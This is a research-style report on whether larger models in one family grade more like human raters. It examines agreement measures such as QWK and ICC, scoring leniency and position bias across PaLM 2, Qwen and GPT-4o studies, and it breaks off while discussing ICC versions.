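# Does a larger language model grade more like a human? Model size, agreement and scoring bias within one family

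## How a language model gives a mark, and how its marks are compared with human ones

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It can then answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. It can also mark an essay using a scoring guide, or choose the better of two answers to the same question. People have tried using such models to grade school essays, handwritten examinations, news summaries and the output of other language models. In this report, a model used this way is a *grader*. Many researchers use the word "judge" instead and call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

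Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and the larger ones cost more to run. A larger model might be worth the money as a grader because its marks agree better with those of human raters, or because its systematic errors, such as marking too harshly or favouring whichever answer comes first, are smaller. People often assume that it is worth the money because it will mark more like a person, which combines the two claims. Either can be true without the other, for reasons that depend on how a model arrives at a mark and what the usual measures of agreement count.

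### Marking one text and choosing between two

To get a mark for a single text, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, the quality to assess and a scale, such as 1 to 5. The model answers with a number on that scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call this pointwise scoring. The mark may be holistic (one number for the whole essay) or analytic (separate numbers for traits such as grammar and organisation).

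The other common task is to choose the better of two texts. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a language model's choices to train another model. Their prompts start with an introduction to the task and sometimes a few worked examples, followed by the source text and two candidate answers. The prompts end with a stub such as "Preferred Response=", so that the model writes its choice next, "1" or "2". Wang and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the model sees both texts in one prompt and scores each.

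Scoring single texts and choosing between two texts expose different faults. A grader that takes a full point off every text will still pick the right one of two, so an experiment with pairs cannot detect harshness. An experiment with single texts cannot detect a bias toward the first answer, because the grader sees only one answer at a time. A finding about model size from one task therefore needs further evidence before it can be applied to the other.

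### From probabilities to a mark

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. When the prompt ends where the mark belongs, most of the probability normally falls on the tokens that stand for marks.

The simplest way to get a mark is to read it from the model's written answer. Researchers often set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero, so that the model always writes its most probable token. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses this method. At a higher temperature, the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same essay can receive different marks on different runs.

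Written marks throw away information. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave two reasons for wanting something finer. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and models tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. Their remedy was to multiply each possible mark by its probability and add up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

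Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to two essays (the numbers are invented):

| | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Written mark | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay X | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Essay Y | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.60 |

Both essays get a 3 if the researcher uses the mark the model writes. The weighted average separates them by 0.65 of a point, because the model came close to giving X a 4 and Y a 2.

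Some developers do not reveal token probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the weighted average by asking for the mark many times at a higher temperature and averaging the answers. *Which is better?* (2023) describes this method alongside the written mark and the weighted average. Liu and colleagues could not see the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, so they sampled 20 marks for each text. If 20 samples for essay X matched the model's probabilities exactly, they would be one 1, two 2s, nine 3s, seven 4s and one 5, which again average 3.25.

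The choice of method affects extreme marks as well as ties. A weighted average reaches the top or bottom of the scale only if the model puts all its probability on that one token, so the method by itself can pull extreme marks inwards. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses a separate prompt for each aspect of an essay and applies the weighted average to a scale from 0 to 9, so an exact 0 or 9 will be rare. If the prompt asks for an explanation before the mark, the probabilities depend on the explanation the model wrote, and another explanation might have led to a different mark. If an experimenter uses one method for a small model and another for a large one, part of any difference between their marks may come from the method.

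With pairs, the relevant tokens are "1" and "2". Lee and colleagues take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to one. For example, if the prompt shows answer A first, the model might put 0.70 on "1". When the researcher swaps the answers and asks again, the model might put 0.40 on "2", which is now A's position. As written text, the two verdicts would contradict each other, because the model would choose whichever answer came first. Averaging 0.70 and 0.40 gives A a support of 0.55, a narrow preference. Lee and colleagues average over both orders for every pair. This removes most of the effect of order from the final verdict, but it does not change the model, so measuring the strength of that effect requires looking at the two orders separately.

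### What a comparison within one family controls

A model's size is usually measured by its number of *parameters*, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A *model family* is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under the same name and generation. Meta's Llama 3.1 family has models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family ranges from 0.6 to 235 billion. A *size series* is two or more models from one family that differ mainly in their number of parameters and grade the same items.

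If a model with 70 billion parameters from one company agrees better with teachers than a model with 8 billion from another, size is only one of many possible causes. The companies will have used different training texts, tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens), internal designs and methods of teaching the model to follow instructions. Many of these are the same within a model family. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the Qwen3 models learned from the same roughly 36 trillion tokens and use the same tokenizer.

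Using models from a single generation also matters, because a comparison that mixed generations would partly measure a year's progress in training. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Qwen Team found that the base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the previous generation's 14-billion-parameter model.

Even so, a size series is some way from a controlled experiment in which only the number of parameters changes.

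A model's size may be secret. The comparison tables in *Qwen3 Technical Report* give no sizes for OpenAI's and Google's closed models, and Lee and colleagues, who work at Google, identify the company's PaLM 2 models only by labels such as "Extra-Small" and "Large". In such families, readers may know which model is larger, or infer it from names and prices, but they can't tell whether it is twice or fifty times as big.

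Some models have two parameter counts. A "dense" model uses all its parameters to produce each token, while a "mixture-of-experts" model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. It is therefore larger than a dense 32-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by active ones.

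Small models may also have been trained to imitate larger ones. The dense Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and the smaller of the two mixture-of-experts models, get much of their final behaviour from what the Qwen Team calls strong-to-weak distillation. They are first trained on answers that a larger Qwen3 model has written. They then generate their own answers, and training adjusts their token probabilities to resemble those of the larger model. The 32-billion model, which serves as one of the teachers, went through a longer training process. Moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters in this family therefore also changes the training method. Because marks come from token probabilities, a small model may well inherit its teacher's marking habits, which would make size seem to matter less than it does.

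Meta's Llama 3 models also differ in more than size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides development into pre-training, where a model learns to predict text on a massive scale, and *post-training*, where it learns to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. It also trained the smaller models for much longer than the most efficient use of computing power would call for at their size. Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is about 37 per parameter for the largest model and nearly 1,900 for the smallest.

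The experimenter can also introduce differences other than size. Large models need a lot of memory, so researchers often run them in a compressed form that stores each parameter with fewer digits, as *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* does with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. If the small model in a series runs uncompressed, the comparison reflects compression as well as size. Qwen3 models can answer at once or after written reasoning, so the setting has to be the same for every model in the series.

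Within-family comparisons are still useful. They remove the most obvious alternative explanations, and they match the choice a buyer faces between the models a developer has released. But they show what happens when one moves up a product range, and attributing the change to parameter count alone requires a further inference.

### Measures of agreement

A model's mark is compared with a human *reference score*, which can be one rater's mark, the average of several raters' marks, or a mark that an expert decides on after raters disagree. Human raters differ, and their level of agreement with one another, called the *human ceiling*, limits how much agreement one can reasonably expect from a grader.

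For pairs of answers, the usual measure is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the answer that the human preferred. Blind guessing scores 50%. The details differ between experiments. Wang and colleagues gave half a point when the grader found a tie, and on one of their two test sets they kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which all human judges agreed. Dropping the contested pairs tends to raise the scores of all graders.

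For marks on a scale there are several measures, and they can rank the same two graders in opposite orders.

*Correlation*, usually Pearson's *r*, measures how closely the grader's marks and the human marks fit a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient uses only the rank order. Neither reflects the general level of the marks. If four essays have human marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though every mark is one point too low.

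*Exact agreement* is the share of texts to which the grader and the human give the same mark. In the example above, it is zero. A miss by one point lowers it as much as a miss by four. It also isn't corrected for chance agreement, so if the human gives 60% of the essays a 3, a grader that always gives a 3 reaches 60%.

The *mean signed difference* is the average of the grader's mark minus the human mark. A negative value indicates *severity* and a positive one *leniency*. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the mean can be zero even when individual errors are large. Many researchers therefore also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign. A more elaborate method, many-facet Rasch measurement, estimates each rater's severity together with the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the people assessed.

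*Spread* here means the standard deviation, the typical distance of marks from their average. A grader shows *spread compression* when its marks have a smaller spread than the human marks. Its marks cluster in the middle of the scale, and it separates strong work from weak less than people do.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how closely raters give the same marks to the same texts, and it has several versions. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) uses the version called ICC(3,1). For two raters, it equals twice the covariance of their marks (the correlation times both standard deviations) divided by the sum of the two variances. This version falls when one rater's marks are more spread out than the other's, but it ignores whether one rater gives higher marks on average. Another common version, based on a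 two-way random-effects model, counts that difference in average as disagreement, so an ICC is hard to interpret if its version isn't stated. An ICC can also compare a model with itself. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses one to check whether repeated runs of the same model match, though a model can be perfectly consistent across runs and still disagree with every teacher.

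### Quadratic weighted kappa

The most common index in essay scoring is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, who gathered 65 studies. It starts from a table with human marks in the rows and the grader's marks in the columns, where each cell holds the share of essays with that combination. Each disagreement has a cost, the square of the distance between the two marks: one point apart costs 1, two points cost 4, three points cost 9. Adding up the costs gives the observed disagreement. A second table shows what would happen by chance, if both sides used each mark as often as they really do but without any connection between them, and its costs add up to the expected disagreement. Then

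QWK = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

The squaring assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend. de Raadt and colleagues report that some methodologists advise against weighted kappas altogether, because the choice of weights is arbitrary and different weights give different values.

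The table also obscures what the number depends on. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, complained that the customary definition was cumbersome and showed that one can do without the table, since the observed disagreement is just a sum of squared differences between paired marks. Write μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and spread of the human marks, μ₂ and σ₂ for those of the grader, and *r* for the correlation. The average squared difference is

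σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)²

If the two sets of marks had no connection, *r* would be zero and the third term would vanish. Dividing the expression with that term by the expression without it, and subtracting the result from 1, leaves

QWK = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

de Raadt and colleagues give the same formula with a small correction for the number of texts, which hardly matters beyond a hundred or so.

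In a made-up example, human marks have a mean of 3.5 and a spread of 1.0. Grader A's marks have the same mean and spread, and correlate with the human ones at 0.7. Its QWK is (2 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 1.0) / (1.0 + 1.0 + 0) = 0.70. Grader B orders the essays better, with a correlation of 0.8, but its marks have a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 0.7. Its QWK is (2 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.7) / (1.0 + 0.49 + 1.0) = 1.12 / 2.49, or about 0.45.

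| | Correlation | ICC(3,1) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Grader B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Grader B, one point added to every mark | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grader B, one point added and spread widened to 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the verbal scale that Li and colleagues use for QWK, A's agreement is "good" (0.61 to 0.80) and B's is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60). But B ranks the essays more accurately. Its agreement is lower mostly because it marks too severely, and adding one point to every mark would raise its QWK above A's. A is harder to correct, because shifting or stretching its marks would not improve the order in which it ranks the essays.

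"More like a human" therefore covers at least three things: the order in which a grader ranks texts, the average of its marks, and their spread. Suppose A and B are two sizes of one model family, and A is the larger. An experimenter who reports QWK will conclude that size helps a great deal, while one who reports correlation will conclude that it does harm, and both will have calculated correctly. The three properties need not improve together as a model grows.

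These figures do not separately show two other kinds of bias. *Position bias* is the tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. The direct test is to present each pair in both orders. *Self-preference* is the tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others. It is hard to measure because a model that gives its own summaries high marks may simply have written good summaries. Liu and colleagues studied a related question, whether a model favours machine-written text in general. They took pairs of summaries, one by a person and one by a model, and grouped the pairs by which summary human judges had preferred. They then compared the grader's average marks for the human and model summaries within each group.

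## Three sizes of PaLM 2 choosing the better of two answers

The early case for larger graders came from work on training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method usually takes tens of thousands of human choices. Lee and colleagues estimated that one human choice between two summaries cost about 67 cents, compared with 6 cents for a language model at 2023 prices. This makes it attractive to replace the people with a language model, provided that it chooses as they would.

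### Anthropic's forecast

According to Lee and colleagues, the first to try this were Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a language model decide which of two answers was less harmful, using a short list of written principles. Before relying on its choices, they tested whether models could recognise the better answer.

The test had 438 pairs. The researchers had written 221 of them for an earlier project, but models by then got well over 90% of those right, so they added 217 harder ones. Many of the new pairs involved subtle questions of harm, and in some the evasive answer was the worse one. The researchers gave the language models each pair as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). For comparison, they also tested preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

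Accuracy rose with model size, and the larger models did much better when they wrote out some reasoning first. The researchers wrote that the trends suggested models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback.

This forecast is narrow. It extrapolates a trend and compares one kind of model with another, but does not cover how often two people would agree. The researchers also built each pair to have a right answer and decided themselves which answer was right. Success on these pairs is good evidence that larger models recognise harmful answers better, but weaker evidence about ordinary pairs, where people may disagree about which answer is better.

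### The procedure at Google

Lee and colleagues (2023, published in 2024) compared the choices of Google's PaLM 2 models with those of ordinary human raters. The models had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. In three separate tasks, they chose the better summary of a Reddit post, the more helpful reply in a conversation, and the less harmful reply. For each task, the team drew 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of answers from human choices that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected.

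For summaries, the most successful prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked the model to explain which summary was better before it chose. The researchers then averaged the model's probabilities for each summary over both orders of presentation and counted the one with the higher average as its choice.

The optional written reasoning raised the large model's agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0% with this detailed prompt, and from 76.1% to 77.5% with a shorter one.

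Lee and colleagues varied the size of the grader on the summary task only.

| PaLM 2 model | Agreement with the human choice | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Small (XS) | 62.7% | 56% | second (99%) |
| Small (S) | 73.8% | 21% | second (91%) |
| Large (L) | 78.0% | 18% | first (94%) |

Agreement rises by 11 points from the smallest model to the middle one, and by 4 points from the middle one to the largest. Google did not disclose the parameter counts, so it is unclear whether the benefit of size was levelling off or the second increase in size was smaller.

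All three percentages overstate how often the models agree with human raters, because for the summary task the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater had been confident (those scored 1, 2, 8 or 9 for confidence), presumably the pairs where one summary is plainly better. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an earlier estimate that human raters of this dataset agree with one another 73–77% of the time, and concluded that the model did well in absolute terms. But that estimate covers the whole dataset, and people would probably agree more often on the confident pairs. The selection affects the comparison between model sizes less than the comparison with humans, because all three models saw the same kind of pair.

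On the other two tasks, the large model's best results were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, with no figures for the smaller models. The 78% agreement figure comes from the most favourable of the three tasks, with its hard cases removed.

Changing the prompt affected agreement about as much as moving up one model size. Adding eight worked examples to the large model's prompt lowered its agreement on summaries to 69.8%, below the small model's score in the size comparison. The large model's 78.0% also came from the best of eleven prompts tried on it. If the smaller models would have done better with a different prompt, the table overstates the effect of size.

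Lee and colleagues trained one summariser on the large model's choices and another on the extra-small model's. Human evaluators preferred the first to a baseline without this training 71% of the time, and the second 68% of the time. This 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and was much smaller than the 15-point gap between the graders. One possible reason is that the graders' preferences were averaged over both orders of the summaries. A grader that gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes second ends up at 0.5 for both, which gives the reward model almost nothing to learn from but doesn't teach it anything false.

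### How much of the gap was position bias?

The third column of the table shows how often a model picked the same position before and after the swap, and so chose a different answer. Random choice would do this on half of the pairs. The extra-small model did it on 56% of the summary pairs, so it was less consistent than chance. In nearly all of these cases, it picked the summary shown second both times.

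Lee and colleagues concluded that position bias is inversely correlated with model size. The three figures do fall as size increases, but almost all of the fall is between XS and S. From S to L, the bias reversed direction and stayed nearly as strong, which complicates the conclusion. Across all verdicts in both orders, the figures imply that XS chose the second position about 77% of the time and S about 59%, while L chose the first about 58% of the time.

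The researchers suggested that position bias may be one reason the smaller models agreed less with people. A rough calculation shows how much of the difference it could explain. If averaging left each model guessing on the pairs where it stuck to one position, it would have got half of those pairs right. To reach the reported totals, it must then have been right on about 79% (XS), 80% (S) and 84% (L) of the remaining pairs, and nearly the whole gap between XS and S would come from position bias. If the models instead got 60% of those pairs right, the figures for the remaining pairs become 66%, 77% and 82%, and much of the gap would come from XS being worse at judging summaries. Only separate agreement figures for the two groups of pairs could show how much position bias contributed.

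### Agreement in a later and longer size series

Three models of unknown size, tested on one task, are weak evidence for a general rule. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the same default prompt, using 6,500 human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Visitors can declare a tie, so random choice scores 33%, and the percentages are not comparable with those for PaLM 2.

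The researchers also had each grader compare the answers of 26 chatbots with those of a fixed baseline. They ranked the chatbots by the results and correlated this ranking with the one from human votes.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | Agreement on single pairs | Rank correlation for 26 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
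| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

Agreement on single pairs rose with each increase in model size, as it did for PaLM 2. But a rule that always picks the longer answer reaches 42% agreement. Of the three graders below 7 billion parameters, the two smallest did worse than that rule and the third did no better. The tenfold increase from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised agreement by 5 points.

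Adding more comparisons made the ranking of chatbots more accurate, because errors on single pairs partly cancel out. It did not change the agreement rate, but it made the estimate of that rate more precise. A small grader can therefore be useful for ranking systems even if it is poor at judging any given answer. The 3-billion-parameter model did no better on single pairs than a rule of picking the longer answer, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.82. On rankings, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models.

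Salinas and colleagues then searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and way of handling answer order, across three model families. Larger models generally did better, but agreement varied widely for any given model. The format required for the verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model, especially for small graders. Small and large models also tended to do better with different prompts, which adds some weight to the worry about giving PaLM 2 XS a prompt picked for PaLM 2 L. Asking for an explanation lowered agreement, contrary to what Lee and colleagues had found for summaries.

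With tuned settings, the best graders in three size classes (under 10 billion parameters, up to 32 billion, and up to 72 billion) agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors on 45%, 47% and 49% of new pairs. On human-judged pairs from the PandaLM project, agreement was 67%, 78% and 76%, so the middle class did best. The three graders may come from different model families, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the largest model doesn't always agree with people most often.

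Among the best configurations in the search, those that changed their verdict more often when the two answers were swapped also agreed less with humans (a correlation of −0.789). This is partly arithmetic, because if a person prefers one answer and the grader picks the same position both times, the grader must disagree with that person once.

### Position bias in multiple-choice tests

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, followed the effect of position up to models with more than a trillion parameters. Their work is recent, from October 2026, but they did not study grading. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and moved the correct answer from option (A) to (B), (C) and (D) in turn. Their measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst position. Within the Qwen3 family, the gaps in English,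 in percentage points, were:

| Qwen3 parameters | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 30 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 235 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

The researchers concluded that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias. The evidence clearly supports this for the step up from the smallest model. Above 8 billion parameters, the position-bias gap keeps shrinking when the model reasons first, but without reasoning the largest Qwen3 model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The gap also depends on the language of the questions, and in Arabic the 32-billion-parameter model had a gap of 29.5 points even when it reasoned first.

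Position mattered even less in "thinking" modes, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, showed almost no effect of position in this mode. The results were broadly similar when the models had to find a fact in one of twenty documents, where position mattered less to begin with.

These results can't be assumed to hold for grading. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, and a model that can work out the answer doesn't need to rely on the option's position. A grader often compares two answers of similar quality with no fact to decide between them, so a slight preference for one position can change the verdict. Reasoning may also help less in grading, because it can derive the answer to a sum but not which of two summaries is better.

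### Position bias in grading

Early tests of graders found position bias in the strongest models of the time as well. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the bias was strong in Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most graders favoured the first answer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer models on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged comparisons between chatbot answers. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and reported how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. The models include five pairs in which both models come from the same developer and generation. Their sizes are secret, so "larger" here means more expensive.

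| Larger model | Lean | Smaller model | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | GPT-4o mini | 0.047 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.013 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro does much better than the smaller Flash, but size may not be the only reason, because the researchers let Pro reason briefly and switched reasoning off for Flash. In the two older OpenAI pairs, the larger and smaller models barely differ. In the newest pair, the larger model has a much stronger bias.

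Ties may distort these figures. If a grader always named a winner, its lean could be at most half its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a flip rate of 0.122, which would limit its lean to 0.061, but its lean is 0.125. MT-Bench allows ties, and if a tie counts as anything other than half a win, a grader that often declares ties will seem to lean when it does not.

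The flip rates are more favourable to larger models. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs and its mini version on 13.7%. On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, the rates were 10.5% and 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were nearly level on MT-Bench (3.8% and 4.1%) and further apart on JudgeBench (2.2% and 8.5%). In both families the larger model's advantage was greater when one answer was objectively correct, as we would expect from the multiple-choice results.

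Within a single size series, too, a model can have little lean but a high flip rate. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, pick the best of several pictures for each of 300 prompts. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the first picture in about 48% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter model chose it in 27.3%, close to the 27.8% that an even spread would give, but its choice still changed with the order on 43% of prompts.

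Later results also make the reversal between PaLM 2 S and L less surprising, because a model's preferred position can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer, on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared news summaries and usually chose the second when order swayed its verdict. So users can't predict which position a grader will favour from its size, or even its name.

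Position can matter even when the grader sees a single text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) reordered the scoring guide, for example putting the description of a 5 first and that of a 1 third. They measured how strongly graders favored scores listed in particular positions, on an index from 0 (no preference) to 1. On a five-point scale, the index fell from 0.080 to 0.019 between the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It was nearly the same for Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters (0.040 and 0.042), and rose from 0.069 to 0.114 between Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion. The researchers concluded that the strength of the bias depends on model family, not size.

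They also varied how much GPT-OSS reasoned before giving a mark. On a set of short stories, moving the 20-billion-parameter version from low to medium effort cut its bias by more than two thirds (from 151 to 43 on their test statistic), but at high effort the figure rose to 58. Longer reasoning nearly eliminated position bias in DeepSeek's multiple-choice answers, but not in marks given from a scoring guide.

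## GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini marking medical students

In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini give separate marks to conversations in which medical students questioned patients about their symptoms. Separate marks can show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh, which pairwise comparisons cannot.

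The 21 students, all in Germany, each talked to four fictional patients. The transcripts appear to come from a University of Münster experiment that Brügge, Ricchizzi and colleagues described in *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* (2024). In that experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 simulated patients with a slipped disc, a stroke, meningitis and concussion, and the students had six minutes to question each one in a chat window.

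Two people with medical expertise marked the conversations on eight items, such as taking the lead, asking questions in a logical order and summarising at the end. Each item gets a mark from 1 (does not meet the criterion) to 5 (fully meets it). The models marked the same transcripts on the same items.

### Two temperatures and two prompts

Jung and colleagues ran each model at two temperatures and with two prompts, which makes eight configurations, four for each size.

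Temperature adjusts how random a model's answers are by raising each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would write "4" with probability 0.60 and "3" with probability 0.40 (the numbers are invented). At 0.7, the higher setting in this experiment, the probabilities become 0.64 and 0.36. At 0.2, the lower setting, they become 0.88 and 0.12, so the model will usually repeat its mark when asked again.

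The regular prompt lists the eight criteria and asks for a mark on each, with a two-sentence explanation. The "expert persona" prompt contains the same list but opens with a definition of clinical decision-making and tells the model to act as a rater with medical expertise. The researchers expected the persona to bring the marks closer to those of the human experts.

### Agreement with people and agreement among graders

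Jung and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC).

| Raters compared | ICC |
|---|---|
| The two humans | 0.45 |
| Humans and GPT-4o mini | below 0.20 |
| Humans and GPT-4o | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini configurations with one another | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4o configurations with one another | 0.77 to 0.91 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human markers about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better, which is possible when people's marks are noisy. GPT-4o mini hardly agreed with the human markers at all.

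Yet the four configurations of GPT-4o mini agreed with one another better than the two humans did. This agreement could have misled someone who had only those four sets of marks into thinking the marking was sound, because configurations of one model are not independent raters. If the model misreads a criterion, it will probably do so at both temperatures and under both prompts, and the shared mistake will count as agreement.

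Repeating the marking doesn't reveal the problem either. Each configuration marked every student twice, and the two rounds agreed well for most configurations, with ICCs of about 0.76 to 0.87. Only GPT-4o mini at the higher temperature with the expert prompt was less consistent.

Using models from different companies makes the graders more independent, but they can still share errors. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models from four companies mark 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). No model had an ICC above 0.47 with the teachers' marks, but most had an ICC above 0.80 with the most common mark among the 18 models.

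The models also ranked differently against the teachers than against the models' consensus. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed best with the teachers and second worst with the consensus. GPT-4.1 mini agreed more with the consensus than the full GPT-4.1 did (0.892 against 0.864), but less with the teachers (0.392 against 0.421). A school that chose between the two by consensus would have picked the one that graded less like its teachers. Jukiewicz notes that tired or overly lenient teachers can be wrong too, in which case the consensus may be the better guide. But agreement among the models doesn't show that they are right, because models that share an error will also agree.

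### Both sizes were lenient, the smaller one more so

The human raters' average mark was 3.19. The averages for the eight configurations are calculated from the regression coefficients that Jung and colleagues published, with the distance above the human average in brackets.

| Temperature | Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | regular | 3.52 (+0.33) | 3.29 (+0.10) |
| 0.2 | expert persona | 3.80 (+0.61) | 3.43 (+0.24) |
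| 0.7 | regular | 3.79 (+0.60) | 3.30 (+0.11) |
| 0.7 | expert persona | 3.92 (+0.73) | 3.44 (+0.25) |

Both models marked more leniently than the humans in all four settings. On average, GPT-4o mini's marks were 0.57 of a point higher than the humans' and GPT-4o's were 0.18 higher, a gap about two thirds smaller. GPT-4o's smallest gap, 0.10 of a point, could be due to chance in a sample of 21 students. Chance is a less likely explanation for its gap of about a quarter of a point with the expert prompt.

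A few tenths of a point matter here because the students' scores were so close together. The standard error of the human average implies that the students' averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.25. Even GPT-4o mini's smallest excess over the human average is larger than that. If a medical school let the model mark some students and people mark the rest, a student's standing could depend mostly on whether the model or a person marked them. Jung and colleagues warn against dividing the work this way.

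The larger model's marks were also less sensitive to the settings. Across the four configurations, GPT-4o mini's averages varied by 0.40 points and GPT-4o's by 0.15. With the regular prompt, the higher temperature added 0.26 points to GPT-4o mini's average and almost nothing to GPT-4o's, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A higher temperature makes marks more random, which raises the average when the less probable marks are mostly higher than the most probable one.

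The persona raised marks but did not bring them closer to the experts'. At the lower temperature, it raised them by 0.27 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for GPT-4o. The difference between the two models could easily be chance, and two prompts are too few to show whether rewording the prompt generally affects larger models less.

### Ranking or leniency?

The leniency makes the agreement results harder to interpret, because only some versions of the ICC count a difference in average marks as disagreement. Jung and colleagues used one of these versions to compare a model's two rounds of marking. For pairs of different raters, they specify only a "two-way model", which could mean a version that counts this difference or one that doesn't.

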